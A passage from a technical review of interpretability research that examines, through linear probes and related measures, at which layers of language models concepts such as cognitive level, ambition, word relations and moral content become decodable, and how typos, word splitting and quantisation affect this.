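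For words split into two pieces, copying the hidden state after the third block closed at least 80 per cent of the gap between the failed and successful runs. For words split into six pieces, this took the state after the seventh block. (Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so they call these layers 2 and 6.) Going from two pieces to three increased the required depth by about three blocks, and each further piece increased it by less than one. This is a small-scale example of depth increasing with the amount of material to combine, while the words stay equally familiar and abstract.

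Busigin and Pinter found the same process in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers of twelve models. A linear probe on Llama2-7B's hidden states after the third block also predicted whether a split word would end up close to its intact form, with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. This task was fairly easy, though, because the probe only had to separate the most successful fifth of the words from the least successful.

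In an 18-layer model such as Gemma-2B, 6 to 30 per cent of the depth corresponds roughly to layers 1 to 5. Accuracy on STSA rises most in the same layers, so splitting the important words in a review could well delay the layer at which sentiment becomes decodable. Neither study tests this, since both measure the recovery of words, not of concepts that depend on them.

### Misspelled words

When Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in a word, Llama2-7B's hidden states matched the correctly spelled word at most about 40 per cent of the time, half the rate for split words. The match rate peaked around layer 15 in both cases. With a fixed threshold, the lower match rate would still make misspelled words seem to become readable at a later layer, and the same effect could explain part of the delay in Gemma-2B.

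A typo changes the letters in a word and usually also makes the tokeniser split it into more pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). In one version, they misspelled "young" as "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". In a control version, they kept the correct spelling but split the word into the same number of pieces, "y" and "oung".

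They then looked for neurons (single units in the feed-forward networks) that responded specifically to typos. Each neuron's score was

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right),$$

where $s_n$ is its average activation on each version. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last fifth. If these neurons repair typos, the repair isn't confined to early layers, and its location depends on the model family.

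However, the typo neurons matter at least as much for ordinary reading as for handling typos. Switching them off in the 2B version of Gemma 2 lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on definitions with one typo and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean definitions. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The positions of the typo neurons are therefore only weak evidence about the layers where models correct spelling.

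### Rounding errors from layer to layer

With quantisation, the input is intact and the model's own computations are slightly wrong. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured what happens to these errors by running a 16-bit and a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B on the same text. Let $e_l$ be the difference between their hidden states after layer $l$, and $d_l$ the error that layer $l$ adds. Then $e_l = e_{l-1} + d_l$, and therefore

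$$\lVert e_l \rVert^2 = \lVert e_{l-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_l \rVert^2 + 2\,\langle e_{l-1}, d_l \rangle.$$

The last term depends on the angle between the inherited error and the new error the layer adds. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one has length 2. If they are at right angles, the total error has length $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. If the angle is 120 degrees, the new error partly cancels the inherited one, and the total has length $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, which is less than the inherited error alone.

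Chen and colleagues found that new errors in the trained model tended to oppose the inherited ones. Over the first 48 of its 64 layers, this cancelled half of what the new errors would otherwise have added. A randomly initialised copy showed almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times larger. Removing the cancellation in layers 17 to 48 of the trained model nearly tripled the final error relative to the size of the hidden state. The model had apparently learned to dampen disturbances, although its weights were never rounded during training.

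The 4-bit version lost only 0.43 percentage points on average across six benchmarks, so a visible delay at 8 bits in Gemma-2B is rather surprising. Both results can still be right, because benchmarks test the final output, while a probe can detect damage at layers where the two classes are barely separated and a small error changes many answers. But rounding errors start from zero at the embeddings and build up, so accumulation alone should hurt later layers more, whereas a delayed rise requires significant damage in early layers.

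There is some evidence that early layers are particularly vulnerable. *SliderQuant* (2026) tested Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B by quantising one layer at a time, using 4 bits for both weights and activations. Quantising shallow or deep layers harmed next-word prediction more than quantising middle layers.

The pattern also varies between model families. At 3-bit precision, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) finds that the errors that matter are in the early and middle layers of a Llama model but in the late layers of a Qwen model, so a delay in Gemma may not appear in other families.

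### Probes and prompts at four bits and below

Probes can still work well on heavily quantised models. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. On three natural-language benchmarks, the best AUC was between 0.904 and 0.998. It occurred at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen.

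Aiersilan didn't probe the same models at full precision, so we can't tell whether quantisation moved these peaks. A small shift would be hard to see, because using one fixed layer for all the datasets would lower AUC by at most 0.02. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared quantised models with the originals using layer-by-layer probes and concluded that quantised models keep their internal representations of truth.

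Fu and colleagues also prompted the models to judge statements of varying complexity, which gives some indication of whether quantisation affects harder tasks more. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for single statements and for pairs joined by "and" or "or".

| Model | Version | Single | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 16-bit | 98.09 | 96.99 | 91.43 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2-bit | 96.31 | 93.65 | 68.81 |
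| LLaMA3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.17 | 94.95 | 55.91 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 2-bit (worse of two) | 68.48 | 81.08 | 63.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96.25 | 91.81 | 58.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4-bit, AWQ method | 94.06 | 73.73 | 41.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4-bit, GPTQ method | 95.87 | 93.35 | 55.37 |

Quantisation lowers LLaMA3-70B's accuracy by less than two points on single statements and by almost 23 on "or" statements, which fits the idea that it reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. LLaMA3.1-8B contradicts this idea, losing 29 points on single statements and 14 on "and" statements. In Qwen2.5-14B, the quantisation method matters more than the number of bits, since accuracy on "and" statements falls by 18 points with one 4-bit method and rises slightly with the other.

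Prompted accuracy doesn't show at which layer the damage occurs. Probing the same model on Cities and Counterfact at 16 and 4 bits could show this. The two datasets use the same instruction, so if lower precision delayed linear decodability by more layers on Counterfact, the difference would be hard to attribute to the prompt.

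## Cognitive levels, word relations and human traits

The experiments so far don't isolate the effect of abstraction, because datasets on abstract and concrete topics also differed in prompt format, length and lexical cues. Several studies from 2026 probe abstract material more directly, such as the cognitive level of a question, the relation between two words, or a human trait like ambition. In most of them, the abstract label becomes decodable within the first few layers. This is weaker evidence against the concept-depth hypothesis than it appears, because the words of the text often almost determine the label, so the model has little to compute.

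### Six levels of question

Bloom's taxonomy ranks educational questions and goals by the kind of thinking they demand. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. The ranking is useful for studying concept depth because educators developed it independently, long before anyone probed a language model.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, collected 1,128 questions, 188 for each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Some are student queries from computer science courses, and the rest come from a set of educational multiple-choice questions. Both sources already had Bloom labels. The questions average 13 words. At each layer of four instruction-tuned models, a linear probe predicted a question's level from the last token's hidden state. Chance accuracy was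 16.7 per cent.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli define the Cognitive Separability Onset as the first layer where accuracy reaches 0.90. This is an onset layer with a high threshold, in the terms used for other studies.

| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
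| Gemma-3-4B-it | 34 | 11 | 32% |

Once accuracy is high, it stays high through the remaining layers. Gemma's late onset may exaggerate its difference from the other models. Raimondi and Gabbrielli describe accuracy at layer 5 as consistently high across the four models, although Gemma must still be below 0.90 there. With 1,128 questions, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If Gemma's accuracy stays just below 0.90 for several layers, a tiny difference in accuracy would delay its onset by that many layers.

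### One onset for all six levels

The onset is the layer at which the levels as a whole become distinguishable from one another. The concept-depth hypothesis instead predicts that whatever a Create question requires becomes decodable later than whatever a Remember question requires.

A probe could tell apart the levels of two invented questions, "List the parts of a binary tree" and "Design a data structure for a library catalogue", just by detecting that the second asks for a design. This requires no knowledge of computer science. The design itself might become decodable only at a much later layer, or not at all. Testing the hypothesis with Bloom's levels would require probing for something about the answers, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and plotting a separate accuracy curve for each level.

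Raimondi and Gabbrielli plot accuracy for each level, and all six curves approach their ceiling in the early layers. But the curves still measure how well the probe recognises the type of request. They also depend on one another, because a six-way probe can only recognise a Create question by ruling out the other five levels.

Most of the probe's errors are between neighbouring levels, such as Analyze and Evaluate. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as a sign that the models represent the order of the taxonomy. However, people also find neighbouring levels hard to separate, and questions from neighbouring levels may have similar wording. The one recurring exception is confusion between Apply and Create, which are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect that this happens because both tend to use imperative instructions, which also suggests that wording contributes to the errors.

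### Question verbs

The verb of a question often indicates its level. "Define" and "list" are typical of Remember, "explain" of Understand, "compare" of Analyze, "justify" of Evaluate and "design" of Create. To measure how well such wording predicts the level, Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained classifiers without access to the four models. One used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to rarer words. It reached 73 per cent. Another used sentence embeddings, in which a separate model represents each question as a single vector, and reached 62 per cent.

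The probes reached about 90 per cent. The word counts achieved 77 per cent of the probes' gain over chance, (0.73 − 0.167) / (0.90 − 0.167). Raimondi and Gabbrielli emphasise the remaining gap, which they regard as evidence that the hidden states contain more than surface wording.

They do contain more information than word counts, but word counts are a weak baseline. Word counts can't distinguish "design a test" from "what is the design of this test?". Some verbs in the test set will also appear rarely or never in the roughly 940 training questions, whereas a language model has already learned from its own training text that "devise" resembles "design". Information about word order and synonyms could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the model doesn't represent cognitive demand. The sentence embeddings should have captured synonyms too, so their lower score is a little surprising.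 Perhaps they mostly reflect a question's topic, which is only weakly related to its level.

Rewriting the questions so that all six levels use the same verbs would be a stronger test. Training the probe on the computer science queries and testing it on the other source would also help, because if some levels come mainly from one source, a probe trained on both can gain accuracy by recognising the source.

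### Ambition at layer 0

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried harder to remove lexical cues. They wanted probes that need little compute to monitor which abstract concepts a model represents, and began with ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each concept, they used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write pairs of new texts with roughly the same structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, the text with ambition is "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently", and the text without it is "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty."

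GPT-4o checked every label using a second prompt. Abdelwahab and colleagues then removed all pairs that named the concept or a close synonym, so no ambition text contains a word with the stem "ambit" or "aspir". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. They trained probes on seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens.

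These are the results for ambition in Llama-3-8B.

| Vector | Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | about 50% |
| Average of all tokens | 0 | 87% |
| Last token | 1 | 81% |
| Last token | 15 | 91% |
| Last token | 32 | 92% |

The first result is unsurprising, because at layer 0 the last token's vector is only the embedding of that token, which is often a punctuation mark. The second is surprising, because the average of the embeddings separates ambitious from unambitious texts almost as well as the last token does after 32 layers, even though no transformer block has processed the text.

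The arithmetic of the probe explains how this is possible. For a text of $N$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$, the probe computes

$$\theta^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta^{\top}e_i .$$

Each token contributes a fixed score $\theta^{\top}e_i$ regardless of its neighbours, and the text's score is the average of these, so the probe amounts to a weighted word list. Words like "aim", "milestone" and "excel", which occur in the published ambition examples, presumably score high. Word order makes no difference, so "Jake wants to beat Sarah" and "Sarah wants to beat Jake" get the same score. The probe still reaches 87 per cent, which shows that many cues remain after the obvious words are gone.

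The instructions to GPT-4o probably contributed, because they required the concept to be obvious in the positive examples and completely irrelevant to the negative ones. The probe therefore has to tell texts about striving from texts about, say, old photo albums. It would be harder to tell an ambitious character from one who has considered a promotion and doesn't want it, because both texts would use words about careers.

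Abdelwahab and colleagues report that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when they trained the probes on random labels, and conclude that the probes don't learn the concepts by themselves. But a weighted word list would also fail on random labels, so this control can't rule out that the probes rely on lexical cues.

### What an early onset can mean

When a probe reads only the last token of Llama-3-8B, its accuracy on ambition rises by 41 percentage points by about layer 15, with most of the gain in the first layer. However, 37 of these points are already available from the embeddings before the first layer. Much of the rise may therefore reflect attention carrying information about individual words to the last position, where the probe can read it, rather than the model working out ambition in those layers. Only the last few points clearly require more than scoring words one at a time.

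An early onset can therefore mean either that the model worked out an abstract property within a few layers, or that there was nothing to work out and the cues reached the last token quickly. How quickly they arrive seems to depend on the model. On the same kind of texts, the last-token probe for ambition scores 84 per cent at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B and 69 per cent at layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the two are nearly level by layer 15 (91 and 89 per cent). The early gap probably doesn't mean that ambition is a deeper concept in Qwen.

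The same mechanism may explain why first-layer accuracy is high on Jin and colleagues' emotional datasets, since information about a word like "nightmare" can reach the last token in a single attention step.

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that averaging works only for short texts, and that longer ones need the model's computation. They generated 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences. Only the 11th and 22nd sentences expressed the concept, and the probes were applied word by word. With last-token vectors from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's average output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. The pattern disappeared with a running average of all vectors so far.

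But the vectors in that running average also came from layer 13, so it did poorly despite twelve or more layers of computation. The average dilutes the signal, because one ambitious sentence makes up only about a tenth of the text when it first appears. Averaging the layer-0 embeddings of the current sentence alone would better test whether the concept needs context. This would probably do rather well, given the 87 per cent on short texts.

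### Subtracting what the words provide

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that comparing the accuracy of separately trained probes on a layer and on the embeddings can understate what the layer adds. Suppose that out of 100 words, a probe on the embeddings assigns the correct part of speech to 90. A probe on layer 8 gets 91 right, including 83 of those 90 and eight of the ten that the first probe missed. The difference in accuracy is only one word, but a probe with access to both vectors could get up to 98 right, so layer 8 contributes as many as eight.

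The simple comparison penalises layer 8 for word information that it has lost, as *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains. Conditional probing avoids this by training one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on $B$ joined to the hidden state $H$, and measuring how much the second improves on the first:

$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{L}(B) - \mathcal{L}(B, H).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lowest average logistic loss that a probe of the chosen type can achieve when it predicts the label from the inputs in brackets. Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa than earlier studies had suggested. Their measure no longer raises the scores of early layers for repeating what the embeddings contain or lowers those of late layers for discarding it.

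For ambition, $B$ would be the average of the layer-0 embeddings and $H$ the last token's hidden state at some layer. Plotting the gain by layer would show where the model adds information that a word list can't provide. The method could also help Raimondi and Gabbrielli's case, because their comparison of 73 with 90 per cent uses separately trained classifiers and so may understate what the hidden states add to the question verbs.

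*How High Is 0.6?* recommends pairing such a floor with a ceiling, the best prediction that the full input allows. A ceiling would be useful for Bloom's levels, because people disagree about neighbouring categories, so even a perfect model couldn't match every label.

### Personality and morality

Other abstract human concepts are also decodable early. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used the 60 short statements of a standard personality questionnaire. They trained a five-way probe on the last token to identify which Big Five trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement belongs to. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several other models, accuracy rose sharply to a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2, then stayed roughly level. Smaller and larger models from the same family had similar curves. With only 60 statements, each one changes accuracy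 by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between layers or models are not meaningful.

Harada and Hamada suggest that the concepts depend less on specific facts than on common vocabulary, evaluative language and contextual patterns, which small models also learn. They contrast their result with two 2025 studies, by Cintas and colleagues and Ju and colleagues, which found that the personalities a model adopts in its own responses are easiest to separate in later layers. Recognising that a statement is about extraversion is a different task from answering like an extravert, so the layers where the trait is easiest to decode can differ between the two.

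The same data cast doubt on another piece of evidence that Bloom's levels emerge early. Raimondi and Gabbrielli averaged Llama's hidden states for each level and found that the distances between neighbouring averages grew sharply from about layer 5. They treat this as confirmation that doesn't depend on a probe. But hidden states usually get longer with depth because every block adds to them, and this increases all distances. Harada and Hamada found that distances within each trait's cluster also tended to grow with depth, while the clusters became less distinct. Growing distances between averages are therefore weak evidence that the levels are separating, unless they are compared with the spread around each average.

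*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a companion study could decode moral content from the earliest layer of OLMo-2. Reblitz-Richardson then trains separate probes for six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty, on matched pairs of moral and neutral sentences. In the 1B model, the average cosine similarity between the six probes' weight vectors is between about 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer. Moral content and the relations between these categories both seem to require few layers. However, the probes use an average over all tokens, the same choice that made ambition decodable at layer 0. The sentence pairs were scanned for keywords and matched in length, structure and topic, which should remove the most obvious cues but may leave many others.

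Interventions on these early representations affect probes much more clearly than output. Raimondi and Gabbrielli added the difference between the average Create state and a lower level's average to one model's hidden states, and the probe's predicted level rose by 1 to 1.5 on average. This rise was almost guaranteed, because the added vector points towards the examples the probe has learned to label Create. At layer 5 some of the generated text became more analytical, while at layer 20 it tended to break down into repeated words. Harada and Hamada changed the activity of neurons selective for a trait, and for some traits this moved the probe's prediction to the intended trait in more than 80 per cent of cases. The trait names that the model generated shifted by at most about 50 per cent, often with spillover into other traits.

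### Relations between words

The direction of a relation between two words is harder to infer from a word list. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected", and trained a probe to distinguish the five classes, with chance accuracy at 20 per cent. No test word appeared in the training pairs.

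| Relation | Example | Peak accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym (opposite) | happy, sad | 0.98 |
| Hyponym (more specific) | dog, beagle | 0.84 |
| Hypernym (more general) | dog, animal | 0.75 |
| Synonym (same meaning) | happy, joyful | 0.74 |

This order comes from the probe's accuracy and doesn't correspond to any independent ranking of abstraction. Such a ranking would hardly make sense for hypernyms and hyponyms, since both relations involve the same concepts. "Dog, animal" is a hypernym pair, and "animal, dog" is a hyponym pair. Antonyms may be easy for the probe because many opposites differ by a prefix, as "happy" and "unhappy" do. A probe can learn prefixes even if the test words are kept out of the training set.

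The depths don't follow the order of accuracy either. The accuracy-weighted mean layer differs little between relations, and the peak layers are inconsistent and have wide confidence intervals. The peaks are also slight. For synonyms in Llama, accuracy averages 0.72 over all layers and reaches at most 0.74, so the curve must be almost flat over most of its length.

Diera and Scherp tested whether probes pick up the direction of the relation by swapping the two words in each hypernym and hyponym pair and swapping the labels to match. At layer 0, an average over the tokens is nearly the same before and after the swap, so a probe that relied on it would classify both versions the same way and get one wrong. In Llama's best layers, accuracy fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 on hypernyms but from 0.89 to 0.65 on hyponyms. The smaller models show the same asymmetry. The hidden states evidently contain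 some information about direction, but the hyponym result suggests that the probe also relies on which words appear. A depth curve for the swapped pairs would be more informative than the original curve, because it would show where the model starts to represent more than the two words. Diera and Scherp note that the original and swapped pairs often have different peak layers.

The flat curves may also depend on familiar wording. When Diera and Scherp tested the Llama probes on a new sentence, "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over the layers fell by 25 percentage points, but peak accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92. They infer that the information is still there and only the probe's calibration suffers. But the higher peak may be misleading, because accuracy on one relation counts only pairs with that relation. A miscalibrated probe that labels nearly every pair an antonym at some layer would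 score close to 1 on antonyms there, and picking the best layer for each relation would then select that inflated score.

### A sweep of 175 concepts

The broadest of these studies, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), finds almost no effect of layer depth. It examined 175 concepts, including animals, emotions, professions and programming constructs, in four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The detection score stays between 0.848 and 0.915 at every layer of every model.

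| Share of depth | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3.5-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.889 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| 50% | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 75% | 0.877 | 0.874 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| 100% | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.849 | 0.866 |

The score differs from a linear probe's accuracy. Nalagatla and colleagues feed each token of the vocabulary into the model on its own and record only whether each entry of the hidden state is positive or negative. They define a concept by a list of about 50 tokens. Let $p_d$ be the share of these tokens for which entry $d$ is positive, and $q_d$ the same share among all other tokens. The entry's score is

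$$\text{score}_d = \frac{1 + |p_d - q_d|}{2}.$$

If an entry is positive for 90 per cent of country names and 15 per cent of other tokens, it scores (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. This is the accuracy of classifying tokens by that entry's sign alone if both groups were the same size. The table shows the best entry's score for each concept, averaged over the concepts. Because the best entry is picked from thousands, its score would be well above 0.5 even by chance, but random lists of 50 tokens seldom score above about 0.65.

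Unlike a linear probe, which adjusts thousands of weights to fit labelled texts, this method trains nothing and scores each entry separately. It still needs labels, in the form of the token lists. It also picks the best entry again at each layer, so a flat score across layers doesn't mean the representation stays the same.

The profile is probably flat mainly because the concepts are properties of single words, such as whether "France" is a country, and a model reading a word alone has no context to combine. Nalagatla and colleagues found that combining the signs of several entries separates a concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary with an average AUC above 0.995 in the embedding matrix, before any layer has run. Training is still necessary, since the best entries averaged only 0.60 to 0.68 in three of the models with random weights. But a concept already decodable at layer 0 can't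 show whether harder concepts need more layers.

Detection strength doesn't track abstraction either. In Qwen 3.5-4B, physics, country and language are among the 14 strongest concepts, and bird, sadness and greeting are among the 14 weakest, though "bird" is surely less abstract than "physics". Nalagatla and colleagues attribute some of the weak scores to fine distinctions, such as separating birds from other animals.

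Depth matters much more when the model has to produce something that isn't in the text. Nalagatla and colleagues compared the signs of the last hidden state in "the capital of France is" with the stored signs of every token at the same layer. At 12 per cent of the depth, the closest tokens included "capital", "city" and "currency". London, Madrid and Paris appeared by 38 per cent, but Paris dominated only near 75 per cent. Across eight models, choosing the correct answer from a list of candidates worked best at 74 to 89 per cent of the depth. The general topic appears before the specific answer, as the concept-depth hypothesis would suggest, but lexical cues again explain part of this order because the prompt contains "capital" but not "Paris".

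## Whether the order of concepts holds across many models

If depth is a property of the concept, a concept that becomes decodable early in one model should also do so in others. Few studies so far cover enough models to test this, and their results are mixed. For example, accuracy at decoding whether a statement about a city is true peaks at an early layer in LLaMA-13B but at a late layer in Qwen-1.8B.

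In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tested the order of concepts in 35 models from eight families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The models have 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 29 of them are base models. James Henry is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the paper has not been reviewed. He reported a consistent order of concepts across models in the first version, released in May 2026, but withdrew that finding in a heavily corrected version in August.

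Henry used seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Each has 250 contrastive pairs, in which one text expresses the concept and a matched text does not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs. Henry recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

The pairs don't always match their labels. When human raters checked a sample, none of the ten pairs for moral valence was clean. Most contrasted something morally good with something morally bad, so the "negative" text also had moral content. The results for moral valence are therefore about good versus bad. This mismatch affects the name of the concept more than comparisons between models, because every model processes the same texts and a badly named contrast could still have a consistent place in the order.

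### Separation as a substitute for a probe

Henry doesn't train a classifier at each layer. The measure is the distance between the average hidden states of the two classes, divided by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{(l)} - \bar{h}_B^{(l)} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{(l)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{(l)}\right)}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_A^{(l)}$ and $\bar{h}_B^{(l)}$ are the class means at layer $l$, and $\Sigma_A^{(l)}$ and $\Sigma_B^{(l)}$ are the covariance matrices within each class. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, sums the variances of all entries of the hidden state. If the class means are 6 apart and the spread is 5, the separation is 1.2.

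Separation is quick to compute and avoids the problem of badly fitted probes. But it is only a proxy for linear decodability, because its denominator includes spread in every direction, while a probe is affected only by spread in the direction it uses. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries that are independent and normally distributed within each class, each with a variance of 1, and the class means are 4 apart. The separation is only 4/64, or about 0.06, but a probe aligned with the line between the two means would classify about 98 per cent of texts correctly.

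Separation can also change across layers when decodability doesn't. If the next layer adds variation unrelated to the concept and doubles the overall spread, separation halves, but the aligned probe is as accurate as before. Separation can also keep rising long after a probe has reached 100 per cent accuracy, so the layer with the highest separation may come well after the onset layer.

Henry divides each curve into regions, the "concept allocation zones" of the title. Each region surrounds a local peak, and neighbouring regions meet at the lowest point between their peaks. The regions always cover the whole network, from the first layer to the last. A peak counts if it rises above the higher of the neighbouring low points by at least 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum, and a second threshold merges peaks with only a shallow valley between them. Henry has not validated either threshold against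 known boundaries.

### Kendall's tau

To compare the order of concepts in two models, Henry uses Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of concepts and asks whether the two models put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated.

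Suppose the usual order, from shallow to deep, is negation, sentiment, causation, credibility, and the order in one model is negation, causation, credibility, sentiment. Four concepts make six pairs. The two orders agree on four pairs and differ on two, sentiment with causation and sentiment with credibility. Moving sentiment two places therefore lowers tau from 1 to (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Seven concepts make 21 pairs. If 15 are in the same order and six are reversed, tau is 0.43. A random order gives a tau at least that high about 12 per cent of the time, so a tau of 0.43 in one model is weak evidence. The evidence becomes persuasive only if many models have similar values.

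### From 0.473 to 0.05

Before running the full analysis, Henry predicted that the relative order of concepts would be consistent across architectures. Version 1 compared each of 26 base models with a consensus order and reported a median tau of 0.473. All 26 values were positive. The lowest came from three small models, GPT-2 (0.147), Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.140) and GPT-2-medium (0.077). Version 1 described the prediction as partially supported because the order tended to hold across models but was not fixed.

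For version 2, Henry recalculated the result with the current method of detecting regions, on the 29 base models that had data for all seven concepts. The median tau fell to 0.05, with 17 of the 29 values positive and a p-value of 0.54. In a single model, a tau of 0.05 means that 11 pairs of concepts are in the expected order and 10 are reversed. The result is no better than chance, and Henry marks the prediction as not supported.

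However, version 2 gives a median tau of 0.43 when each concept's depth is measured at its tallest peak. Henry cites a companion analysis of 17 concepts in 28 base models, with a tau of 0.404.

| Analysis | Concepts | Base models | Tau | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 7 | 26 | 0.473 | 74% |
| Version 2, current method | 7 | 29 | 0.05 | 52% |
| Version 2, tallest peak | 7 | 29 | 0.43 | 71% |
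| Companion analysis | 17 | 28 | 0.404 | 70% |

According to Henry, the published description of version 1 isn't detailed enough to determine exactly how the original figure of 0.473 was obtained. It may have referred to 17 concepts rather than seven, because the same passage describes a consensus order "across 17 concepts". In that case the closest counterpart would be 0.404, and the original figure would have been only a little too high. But the text presented it as a test on seven concepts, and for seven concepts the result depends on how one reads the curve.

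The difference between 0.05 and 0.43 comes from the rule for assigning a depth to a concept, since the models and texts are the same. The current method gives each region a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar{S}} \times \left(1 + \frac{C_{\text{peak}}}{\bar{C}}\right) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{L}}$$

Prominence is the peak's height above the higher of the two neighbouring low points, and $\bar{S}$ is the average separation over all layers. $C$ measures how concentrated the variation among all the texts is in a single direction, and $L$ is the number of layers. A region that is wide or stands out from its surroundings can therefore score well even if another region has a higher peak.

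In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, for example, negation has one region that peaks at layer 13 with a score of 0.44 and another that peaks at layer 19 with a score of 0.41. Its relative depth is 27 or 40 per cent, depending on which region represents the concept. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but if the earlier region is chosen in some models and the later region in others when scores are this close, the models no longer share an order of concepts.

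Small shifts also matter when several concepts peak close together. In version 1, certainty and moral valence peaked at layer 23 of GPT-2-XL, sentiment at layer 24 and causation at layer 25. Reversing the order of these four concepts would not require moving any of them more than two layers, but it would reverse five of the 21 pairs and lower tau by nearly 0.5.

The tallest-peak result is probably not due to chance. Using the tallest peak is the more familiar way to read the curve, and the companion analysis gives a similar value with more than twice as many concepts. With 17 concepts, a random order would reach a tau of 0.4 in only about one model in a hundred. But the companion analysis isn't an independent replication, because it comes from the same researcher, includes the seven original concepts, and uses many of the same models. The 28 models also aren't independent observations. Eight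 of the models in Henry's collection are different sizes of Pythia with the same architecture and training data, so they may agree for reasons that don't apply to other families.

Even taken at face value, 0.404 means that about 30 per cent of the pairs of concepts are in the wrong order. The average depths of the 17 concepts range from 21.4 to 81.0 per cent, so concepts at opposite ends of the range probably account for much of the agreement. Henry describes the order as running from syntactic concepts to behavioural ones, which resembles the older finding that syntax comes before semantics in BERT. Henry repeated the measurement in four models with different texts, using about 1,400 pairs per concept written by 14 language models. The broad categories stayed in the same order, but the median change in a concept's peak was 9.4 percentage points. That is about three layers in a 32-layer model,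 enough to swap many neighbouring concepts.

A larger sample weakened another claim about differences between models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) follows the direction that separates the two classes from layer to layer in the same collection of models. The first version found that the best layer for extracting this direction depended on the type of attention a model used. The layer just after a region worked better than the region's peak in 85 per cent of the 13 models with standard multi-head attention, but in only 29 per cent of the seven with grouped-query attention, a variant that saves memory. With 29 models in total, the figures became 76 and 67 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

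### Credibility at both ends of the network

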